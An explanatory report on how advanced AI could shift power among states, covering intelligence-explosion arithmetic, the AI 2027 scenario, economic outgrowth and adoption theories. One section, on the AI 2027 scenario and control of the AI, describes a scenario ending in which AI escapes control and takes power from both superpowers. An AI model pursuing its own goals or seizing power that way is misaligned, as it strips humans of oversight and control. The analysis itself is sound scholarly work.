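# What determines the geopolitical impact of advanced AI, and how much the pace of the technology matters

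## What is meant by power, advanced AI and pace

The geopolitical impact of advanced AI is its effect on the distribution of power among states and on how states deal with one another. Advanced AI means general-purpose AI at least as capable as the best systems of 2026. It includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. Most writers on the subject expect the impact to be large, but they disagree about which states would gain, for how long, and whether the answer depends on how fast the technology improves.

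Analysts who make similar assumptions about what advanced AI will be able to do can still disagree about its geopolitical effects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. By his figures, the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks in that war and lost 31. He argued that such a lead could be decisive even against nuclear-armed rivals, because he expected better sensors and swarms of tiny drones to find and disable their submarines and missile launchers. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, wrote a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection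 from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon assumed, for the sake of argument, that machines would vastly exceed human analytical ability, but he still concluded that a state without them could deter an invasion as long as it could destroy some of the invader's cities.

Aschenbrenner expects the leader in AI to dominate everyone else, while Fearon expects nuclear-armed states to stay safe from conquest. Fearon also doubts some of the feats that Aschenbrenner attributes to superintelligence, so the two agree more about intelligence than about weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough to dominate if AI improves explosively. Fearon writes that his arguments do not depend critically on how soon such systems arrive.

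### Power and how it changes

Analysts use "power" to mean both a state's resources, such as its economy, army or stock of computer chips, and its ability to get its way when others resist. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Kitchen (2026) warns against equating power with either. He treats it as a capacity. Resources raise a state's chance of success, by an amount that depends on the opponent, the aim and the setting. He compares power to a bottle of whiskey, which can make someone drunk but has no effect while it sits on the shelf, and whose effect varies with the drinker. The United States failed to achieve its goals in Vietnam, for example, but few people would conclude that it was less powerful than North Vietnam.

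North Korea shows that greater resources do not always give one country influence over another. Its population is about 7 percent of that of the United States, and its economy is tiny by comparison. Yet, as Fearon points out, the American advantage in wealth, soldiers and warheads has given the United States no noticeable ability to make the Kim regime stop developing nuclear weapons.

This distinction makes power hard to measure. A 2014 revision of Nigeria's economic statistics raised its gross domestic product by 89 percent, but no serious scholar thought the country had become almost twice as powerful. Kitchen argues against any single total of national power, because unlike resources have no common unit and most of them convert poorly into one another. The same objection applies to counts of AI models or data centers, since they measure resources. He also asks whether what matters in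 each field of competition is a state's rank, the size of the gap or the distance from the frontier. The question matters for AI because second place might be nearly as good as first, or nearly worthless.

The *balance of power* is the distribution of strength among states. Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will arm themselves or form alliances to stop any one of them from dominating the rest. Scholars approximate the balance with indices that combine measures such as population and military spending. Kitchen accepts these indices for tracing broad historical patterns but calls it a category mistake to treat them as measures of a state's ability to impose its will.

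A *power shift* is a change in the relative strength of states. A country can lose relative strength while growing richer if its rival grows faster. Technology can cause such a shift without adding weapons. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of the Haber-Bosch process, a German method of making ammonia. The process reduced Germany's need for natural saltpeter in explosives, which slowly unsettled existing alliances and power structures.

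The *security dilemma* is that measures that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the best-known treatment of the idea. A later reappraisal, *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, credits him with explaining how states with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. Each arms against what the other might do and sees the other's arming as a threat. Jervis argued that cooperation is easier when a state loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others. The dilemma also eases when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With AI, states may struggle to tell even civilian applications from military ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two of the contributors to Kreps and colleagues, argue that the two are often functionally identical.

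A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or semiconductors, improves over time and finds uses across the whole economy. TRENDS Group's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry* credits both examples with raising productivity, advancing neighboring sciences and transforming military power, and places AI in the same class. Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose advances and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than specific weapons have. The marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to fix a ship's longitude, began as an aid to commercial navigation but eventually allowed European navies to threaten nations they previously could not.

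### Which AI an argument is about

Definitions of AGI vary enough to change what a claim covers. The RAND collection let each contributor choose one. Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from the language models of 2025 to superintelligence, because he wants his argument to hold across that range. Aschenbrenner's claim about military dominance concerns superintelligence specifically, which he pictures as billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. Evidence that present systems have changed little on the battlefield would therefore be almost irrelevant to his claim. Fearon also objects that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is "more of a placeholder than a definition," and prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do.

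### Five kinds of speed

Arguments about the "pace" of AI conflate at least five quantities. The simplest is the *pace of progress*, which is how fast the best AI systems improve. Experts disagree even about the effects of this one. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI when governments are unsure what their rivals have, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that racing leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security.

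*Abruptness* concerns whether capabilities arrive gradually or in jumps. A tenfold improvement over ten years has the same average pace whether it is spread evenly or arrives entirely in the tenth year, but other states get a decade to adjust only if it is spread evenly. Pruet and colleagues treat gradual and abrupt improvement as limiting cases and add an intermediate case they call "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity.

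They also show how smooth improvement can have sudden effects. Their example is military planning, where a system's depth is the number of successive decisions over which it can reliably work out the consequences. Suppose a maneuver looks attractive for eleven steps but proves ruinous at the twelfth. A planner with a depth of eleven would choose it, while a planner with a depth of twelve would avoid it and could set similar traps for others. One more step of depth is a small technical gain, but it changes which operations are possible. An observer who tracked only test scores could miss when this happened.

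*Catch-up* means a rival closing the gap to the frontier, whether by research, copying or theft. People usually state the gap in months, but how much capability a month represents depends on the pace of progress. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a country six months behind has about 71 percent of the leader's level. If it doubles every three months, that country has 25 percent. A follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in capability, and a constant lag matters less when the frontier slows.

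*Adoption* is the spread of AI through one country's firms, government and armed forces. It depends heavily on institutions. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces assimilate it. He compared an organization that cannot assimilate AI to a diner at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

*Conversion* means turning AI capability into wealth, military strength or influence. It can lag even where adoption is complete. Early factory owners who bought electric motors often used them just to replace a central source of mechanical power, and kept the old layout of the shop floor. Much of the gain came only after they rearranged production around electricity. In Fearon's military example, an AI system might produce a brilliant design for drone swarms, but someone must still build the factories, settle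 thousands of small questions about production and use, and train the forces. People in different parts of an organization want different things, and they hold information that no central planner has. Fearon therefore suspects that the most important military effects may depend on which country can reorganize its defense industry around AI, a task that he thinks has more to do with society and government than with the technology.

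These speeds need not move together. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, consulted technologists, policymakers and scholars who thought China highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI, but possibly better placed than the United States to integrate existing technology into its workflows and weapons. On that account, the United States would make faster progress but might adopt the technology more slowly than China. This was expert opinion from 2023, not a measurement of either country, but it shows that the answer to "who is ahead?" may depend on which speed is meant.

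A mismatch can also arise inside a single armed force, between the pace of science and the pace of shipbuilding. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing research advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made about a century's worth of progress at the old rate, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment.

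### The ceiling

All five speeds describe how quickly something happens, while the *ceiling* is how capable AI eventually becomes, however long it takes. AI might reach the level of a good human expert within three years and then stall, which would be rapid progress with a low ceiling. It might instead take forty years to reach that level and then continue far beyond it. Nobody can tell from a forecast of the next two years which of these futures to expect, but they have very different consequences for a country that starts late. That country eventually catches up if the ceiling is low, because the leader stops improving. If the ceiling is high, the leader may have advanced further by the time the late starter reaches the leader's earlier level.

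RAND's *What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What It Can* (2025) criticizes the common belief that AI's potential is somewhere between vast and unlimited, and argues that AI's limits will help determine its effect on world affairs. Some limits would hold for any machine. Fearon imagines a general who chooses between several lines of attack by tossing a coin in private. No AI could predict the choice before the order goes out, because it would lack the necessary information. He argues that more intelligence also would not supply the missing facts about wars and other events that emerge from vast numbers of interactions.

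Limits of this sort differ from delays in conversion. Money or better robots may shorten the four years it takes to build a factory, but faster progress cannot reveal the result of a hidden coin toss. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science, but argues that a decisive military advantage does not require "godlike" advances, since the coalition that defeated Iraq had only better versions of familiar equipment. If he is right, a lead could be decisive even if the ceiling is fairly low. The question is then whether equipment twenty or thirty years ahead would be enough against an opponent with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have.

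### The position in late 2026

The leading AI models in late 2026 are American, and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. Private firms build both. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal judges that the Chinese Communist Party, by comparison, firmly controls China's long-term strategy. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Other countries are trying to avoid dependence on either superpower. Segal reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf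 states hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it. He doubts that they could ever catch up if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. Chatham House (2026), the British policy institute, thinks their efforts may eventually produce a multipolar but fragmented landscape.

Aschenbrenner and others who expect AI to speed up its own development think a small lead could quickly become decisive. Writers who reason from electricity and earlier industrial technologies expect power to go to the states that adopt AI most widely, wherever the inventions come from. Fearon and those who share his view of deterrence think nuclear weapons limit what a state can gain from even a very large lead. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman propose testing strategies against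 eight possible worlds, derived from three questions about AI, instead of committing to a single forecast.

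## The view that a small lead in fast-moving AI is decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this view its central term, *decisive strategic advantage*, in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Bostrom's own definition, quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), requires enough of a lead for "complete world domination." He thought the chance of such a lead depended on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the transition took days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish it before a second one began, even if the second was only a few months behind. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time, and a lead of a few months might hardly matter.

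Aschenbrenner and others have since developed this into a four-step argument. AI takes over AI research, and progress accelerates. A lead of a few months then amounts to a large gap in capability, which the leader turns into wealth, weapons or control before anyone catches up.

### Automating AI research

The first step in this view dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion." *Recursive self-improvement* is the broader process of AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) applies the term even when people still do most of the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Evidence that AI is helping to build its successors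 therefore doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion is under way.

Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, base their case for rapid acceleration on combining two trends. They estimate that developers can run about ten times as many copies of an equally capable model on the same hardware each year, and that the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow nearly as fast as the AI part of it.

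They calculate that achieving a century of technological progress in one decade would require research effort to increase roughly 600-fold over that decade. Even in their conservative scenario, it increases ten-million-fold. Even after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they think such a decade is more likely than not once AI has caught up with human researchers.

The hardware trends cannot continue indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power. Faster progress after that would need a software feedback loop, in which AI finds better algorithms, and the resulting better AI finds still better ones, without new chips. Most inventions do not have this effect. The Xerox 914 photocopier must have saved Xerox's engineers some time, but it did not lead to ever-faster improvement in photocopiers.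 For AI to sustain such a loop, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the performance of the software, many times over. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

### How far progress could accelerate

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and speeding up most parts of a process still leaves it limited by the slowest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, but lists his paper among what might be the strongest arguments against it.

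Ord's mathematics helps to locate the disagreement. He starts with an equation common in economics, dA/dt = kA^r, where A measures AI capability and k is a constant. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is above 1, capability approaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, but the equation might still fit a long period of growth before that date.

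In some recent models, A is the efficiency of AI researchers and r equals 1 + λ − β. λ falls below 1 when additional researchers duplicate one another's work, and β rises as ideas get harder to find. Growth is explosive only if λ exceeds β. For research across the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse use values of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, which fall far short of that condition. They consider explosive growth more plausible for AI because studies of several kinds of software have generally found that doubling the research effort more than doubles performance. The dispute over diminishing returns is therefore partly an empirical one about whether automated AI research would behave like past software research or like research in general.

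Ord adds a constraint that most of these models leave out, the *generation time*, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and then themselves run twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit, and no singularity can occur however large each improvement is. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Better methods for the main training run take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up, settle into a fast exponential, and then flatten out as AI approached a ceiling.

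Ord does not discuss Thorstad's paper, but his results partly support it because they imply that the most extreme kind of growth is harder to reach. A country that is behind still has reason to worry, since the case for a decisive lead requires fast progress and a high ceiling but not a singularity. A tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would still deliver a decade of progress every year. Ord also expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

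Early measurements may not settle the matter either. Ord shows that we cannot tell from returns over a limited period whether growth will eventually become singular, because the answer depends on the whole curve. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent would look explosive, but growth could keep accelerating in that pattern forever without reaching a singularity.

### What a lead of months is worth

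If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). For a six-month lag, the factor is 1.4 if capability doubles every twelve months, 8 if it doubles every two months and 64 if it doubles every month. Only the ratio of *L* to *d* matters, so halving the doubling time helps the leader as much as doubling the lag. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, it doubles about every 2.6 months and a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 5. At the fivefold annual growth of their conservative scenario, the factor is 2.2.

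The leader stays ahead by the same factor as long as the doubling time is constant. That factor increases only if growth speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two economies that follow the same accelerating growth curve, with the leader one unit of time ahead. The leader is about 20 times larger at the end of the first period and about 150 times larger at the end of the second, although the lag has not changed.

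A lead can also be expressed in years of ordinary progress. If a century of technology arrives in a decade, six months is worth five years at the old pace. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War involved a lead of some twenty or thirty years in military technology. At ten times the old pace, a country would need to be two to three years ahead to match that. Aschenbrenner's claim that months could suffice therefore requires much faster progress. A six-month lead would be enough only if military technology advanced 40 to 60 times as fast as before.

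All these figures assume that the follower neither catches up nor falls further back, and that the ceiling is still far away.

### Why a ratio of inputs is not a ratio of power

The factor describes whatever is doubling, which in these forecasts is usually an input, such as computing power or the number of AI researchers. Intelligence has no agreed unit. Ord cites chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. The rating scale is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent, another natural measure, have risen exponentially. The claim that one country's AI is "64 times as capable" as another's therefore has no clear meaning without a specified measure.

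A large advantage in research effort produces a smaller advantage in results. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up research only about thirtyfold, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. In a separate calculation, they treat thought as 70 percent of research inputs and physical labor and equipment as the rest. The table applies those assumptions to a six-month lead, assuming that both countries start from the same technology and have equivalent laboratories.

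| AI research effort doubles every | Leader's advantage in research effort | Advantage in research speed after duplication | Advantage in research speed with equal physical resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 2 months | 8 times | 4.8 times | 3.0 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 23 times | 8.9 times |

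Doing research nine times as fast as a rival would still be an extraordinary advantage, so diminishing returns alone do not refute the view. But the leader has to sustain the advantage long enough for discoveries to accumulate, and then build things. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and other fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

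### Turning a lead into growth, weapons or control

Tom Davidson examines a peaceful route to dominance in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). For most of recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate have kept the same relative size. AGI combined with capable robots might change this, because a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce still more output. Growth would accelerate, and a larger economy would grow faster. In Davidson's simple equation, an economy that starts twice as large as its rival is three times as large halfway to its own singularity, the point where the equation gives it infinite output, and eleven times as large nine-tenths of the way there. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

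The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks a lead in AI could raise the United States above that threshold, noting that Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

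Davidson is least sure about copying. Followers can buy, steal or reverse-engineer what the leader has to discover. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. In Davidson's example, superintelligent American systems would teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. That would mean blocking profitable sales and accepting slower growth for a time. He thinks this is most likely if an American-led bloc extends its current controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. RAND's economists have modeled a related possibility, in which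 economic feedback keeps widening a lead.

A reader of Davidson's essay on the website LessWrong replied that spying would become much harder once AI did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join a company made up of AI systems. On this argument, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, in the intelligence explosion could outgrow the world, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument is plausible for research secrets but weaker for robots, which a customer can buy and take apart.

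Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. His answer shows that a monopoly on intelligence is far from a monopoly on production. A company might control practically all of the world's high-quality thinking for a limited time and own $1 trillion of machinery and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in nine months, the company would have to double its physical capital every month. Davidson originally thought this unlikely, estimating a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. He later judged fast doubling more plausible if an explosion in software came first.

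Economic dominance might still be temporary, because followers would catch up once the leader ran out of technology to discover. The leader could make it permanent by taking resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have far more energy than all others combined. Davidson leaves open whether the leader could take a larger share of space than its share of the world economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe nearer opportunities, including solar farms on the high seas, rare minerals, sites for power stations and patents.

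A lead in AI could turn into military power faster than into economic power. Aschenbrenner's argument relies on this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse describe what it might involve. They calculate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth, so a country could build such a force in secret. An effective missile defense would let a country strike first with less fear of retaliation, although it is much disputed whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. A larger industrial base would also allow a much larger arsenal. At home, dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them, but an automated army built to obey them would remove that check.

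### What the leader has to keep

On this view, a state's position depends first on the pace of AI progress and the length of its lead. Computing power matters at nearly every step because it determines how many AI researchers a country can run and how many experiments they can perform. Security matters because a lead may consist only of a file containing a model's weights, or trained parameters, and anyone who steals it temporarily closes the gap. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and a country with an eighth of the leader's computing power could run only an eighth as many copies. This is the same disadvantage as a six-month lag when AI doubles every two months.

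*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts these factors into a detailed scenario. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027. China, which has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power and models about six months behind OpenBrain's, steals the weights of one of the company's best systems. The scenario has two endings. In one, the United States slows down enough to bring its AI under control. In the other, it keeps racing, and the AI eventually takes power from both countries.

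That second ending is why control of the AI itself belongs on the list. If a superintelligent system pursues its own goals, the state that built it gains nothing from having been first. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy that it leads, but an uncontrolled superintelligence might lead the hierarchy instead. Anarchy here means the absence of any authority above states. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause.

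Many people who expect a decisive advantage conclude that their own country should race for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, find that this conclusion assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone gains a decisive advantage, that it matters greatly who that is, and that some other state is racing or will race. The second assumption is what makes the race winnable. If AI offers no decisive advantage, the contest is more like competition over GDP, which nobody wins for good and in which a country that comes second can catch up later. Even if AI does offer one, the leader may never gain it, because rivals could threaten to sabotage its projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

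### How the AI 2027 forecast has changed

The forecast in *AI 2027* has moved in both directions since its publication in April 2025. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that when the writing began, the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave even odds of an intelligence explosion. By publication that median had moved to 2028, although the authors still considered 2027 the most likely year. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, shows Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI moving to the end of 2029 in August 2025 and to December 2030 in January 2026.

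The dates began to move closer in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone comes before AGI, so these dates are not directly comparable with the previous ones.

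By August, the group judged in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. Only some of the geopolitical details had proved accurate. Chinese models were about four months behind on one broad index, though the group suspected the real gap was larger, and 12 percent still seemed a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power. But China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario expected, and American companies had weaker security than the fictional OpenBrain. The group also slowed its forecast of what would follow automation, because it had previously left out the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms. Ord's generation time is meant to capture this kind of delay.

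The largest revision came on November 10, 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only even odds of reaching it before 2029.

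The new estimate supports the first step of the argument more than the later ones. If the whole frontier moved at twice its historical speed, a six-month lead would equal one year of progress at the old rate. At three times the speed, it would equal eighteen months. Both are far short of the decades of military technology in Aschenbrenner's comparison. *AI 2027* forecasts much greater acceleration once AI can replace human researchers altogether, and its case for a decisive lead depends on that further acceleration.

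## The view that power goes to the states that adopt AI most widely

*AI 2027* follows a few companies and the two governments behind them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, looks instead at how long whole economies took to absorb earlier inventions. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology shifts power over decades and that the country that adopts it most widely gains the most. That country needs many ordinary engineers who can put the technology to use, but it need not have invented it.

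Ding argued against the *leading-sector* account of how great powers rise, which George Modelski, William Thompson and other political scientists had developed. In that account, a breakthrough creates a few fast-growing industries, and the country that dominates them early earns monopoly profits that let it overtake its rivals. American policymakers feared in the 1980s that Japan would become the leading economic power through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*).

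A leading-sector theorist would judge which country will gain most from AI by comparing the market shares of AI companies. Ding would instead ask how many machine shops, hospitals and insurers use AI well, and would expect the answer to take decades to emerge. He thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States because computers spread through more of the American economy. In a 2026 interview with the bank UBS, he said the United States could draw on software engineers from all over the world, while Japan relied mostly on its own.

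### How the United States overtook Britain

The leading-sector account does not fit the decades before the First World War well. Synthetic chemicals were one of the major new industries, and by 1913 German firms made almost 90 percent of the world's dyes. But the United States, not Germany, replaced Britain as the leading economy.

Ding credits machine tools and the method of manufacture they made possible. Machines cut each part so precisely that any copy would fit any rifle or sewing machine of the same model, and workers no longer had to file parts by hand. The method began in American armories and spread to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. British officials toured American armories as early as 1854 and bought machines for their rifle factory at Enfield, but British industry as a whole was much slower to adopt the method.

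Germany had better research scientists than the United States, but the United States had a broader supply of practical mechanical engineers. Many of them came from colleges that the states founded with federal land after 1862, and their professional societies agreed on standards for screws and other parts. Ding calls such a system of training and shared standards *skill infrastructure*. Electricity, the most famous technology of the period, came too late to explain the American rise. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899, and reached half around 1919.

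The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated national output in the period, in 1990 international dollars.

| | Output in 1870 (billions) | Output in 1913 (billions) | Increase | Output per person in 1870 | Output per person in 1913 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 100 | 225 | 2.2 times | 3,190 | 4,921 | 1.5 times |
| Germany | 72 | 237 | 3.3 times | 1,839 | 3,648 | 2.0 times |
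| United States | 98 | 517 | 5.3 times | 2,445 | 5,301 | 2.2 times |

The United States and Britain began with economies of about the same size, and the American economy ended up far larger. But slightly more than half of American growth came from a population that more than doubled, which machine tools can hardly explain. Output per person is a better test of Ding's theory. It grew almost as fast in Germany as in the United States, which was already a third ahead in 1870. These figures fit Ding's claim that dominating the dye industry did not make Germany the leading economy, but they cannot separate the effect of engineers from that of cheap land, coal and a huge domestic market.

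Ding claims less than his book's title might suggest. He told a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels research institute, that he was asking how technology drove Britain's earlier rise, if it did, and was not offering a complete explanation of that rise. He also tested the theory on more recent data and found that countries with stronger training in software engineering tended to adopt computers more widely. This supports the link between skills and adoption, but the evidence linking adoption to the rank of great powers still comes from three industrial revolutions.

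### The United States and China as adopters

Ding thinks the United States is well placed in what he calls the "AI diffusion marathon." He told UBS that China has exceptional firms and universities at the frontier but is well behind richer countries in using cloud computing and digitizing business records. Chinese companies are also less willing to pay for language models. The experts whom Pavel and colleagues consulted in 2023 leaned toward China instead, so analysts who agree that adoption decides the contest can still disagree about who will win.

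The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan aims for AI agents to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030, according to Gong Ke, a Chinese professor who spoke at a panel summarized in Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026). Ding would want to know what counts as penetration. He gives almost no weight to surveys in which 90 percent of firms report "using AI," because respondents interpret the question differently and exaggerate. He prefers to track job postings for machine-learning engineers and the volume of text that paying organizations process with AI models, though he admits that some of that use is wasteful or recreational.

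Ding looks for a modest level of skill, enough for a developer to take an open model, train it further on an industry's data and show how it could fit into one company's work. A country has the advantage if it has many such people and institutions that carry their methods from one firm to the next. Ding's example is Germany's Fraunhofer network of applied research institutes. For the same reason, he worries about American restrictions on foreign students and cuts to higher education.

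He also worries about accidents. Safety fears slowed the spread of nuclear power, and he thinks more careful regulation might have led some countries to build more of it in the long run. A single AI disaster could similarly delay adoption by years. So a country that rushes to adopt AI might end up using less of it, which complicates advice to simply adopt faster.

### What it takes to adopt a military innovation

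A productive economy does not guarantee an effective army. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out *adoption-capacity theory*, which holds that two factors determine who gains from a military innovation. The first is the financial cost of the equipment, which is lower if civilian industry already makes something similar. The second is how much organizational change armed forces must make in recruitment, training, doctrine and careers to use the equipment well.

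Aircraft carriers required both a lot of money and major reorganization. Britain built the first ones during the First World War, but the United States and Japan did the most to make them the main striking force of a fleet. That meant giving aviators authority over officers who had spent their careers on battleships. The Soviet Union could afford large warships but never built a comparable carrier force. Nuclear weapons required a lot of money but less reorganization. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, cost very little, yet militant groups with long-established methods tended not to adopt it, while newer groups did.

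Horowitz predicts that an expensive innovation will benefit states that are already rich, and that the first to master it may keep the advantage for a long time. When an innovation is cheap but hard for organizations to adopt, he predicts that rich states can lose ground, because they have more old units and careers to protect. He argues that organizations adapt more easily if they are young, spend money on experiments and define their main task broadly. For example, a navy that defines its job as controlling the sea can accept aircraft carriers more readily than one that defines its job as operating battleships.

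He applied the theory to AI in a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He compared AI to the combustion engine, which changed war by powering trucks, tanks and aircraft but was not itself a weapon. If civilian companies develop most of the useful AI, he argued, it will spread quickly and the first army to use it will not stay ahead for long. If the most useful military AI has no civilian equivalent, it will spread more slowly and the first adopter will gain more. In either case, an army must reorganize. He also thought that AI and robotics could weaken the link between a country's population size and its military power, which would help small, rich states.

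By 2026, training a frontier model costs an enormous amount, while running an open-weight model that is several months old costs far less. Horowitz's theory therefore implies that the richest states have the advantage in building the best model, but that many more states can compete in using a good one, where organizational change matters more.

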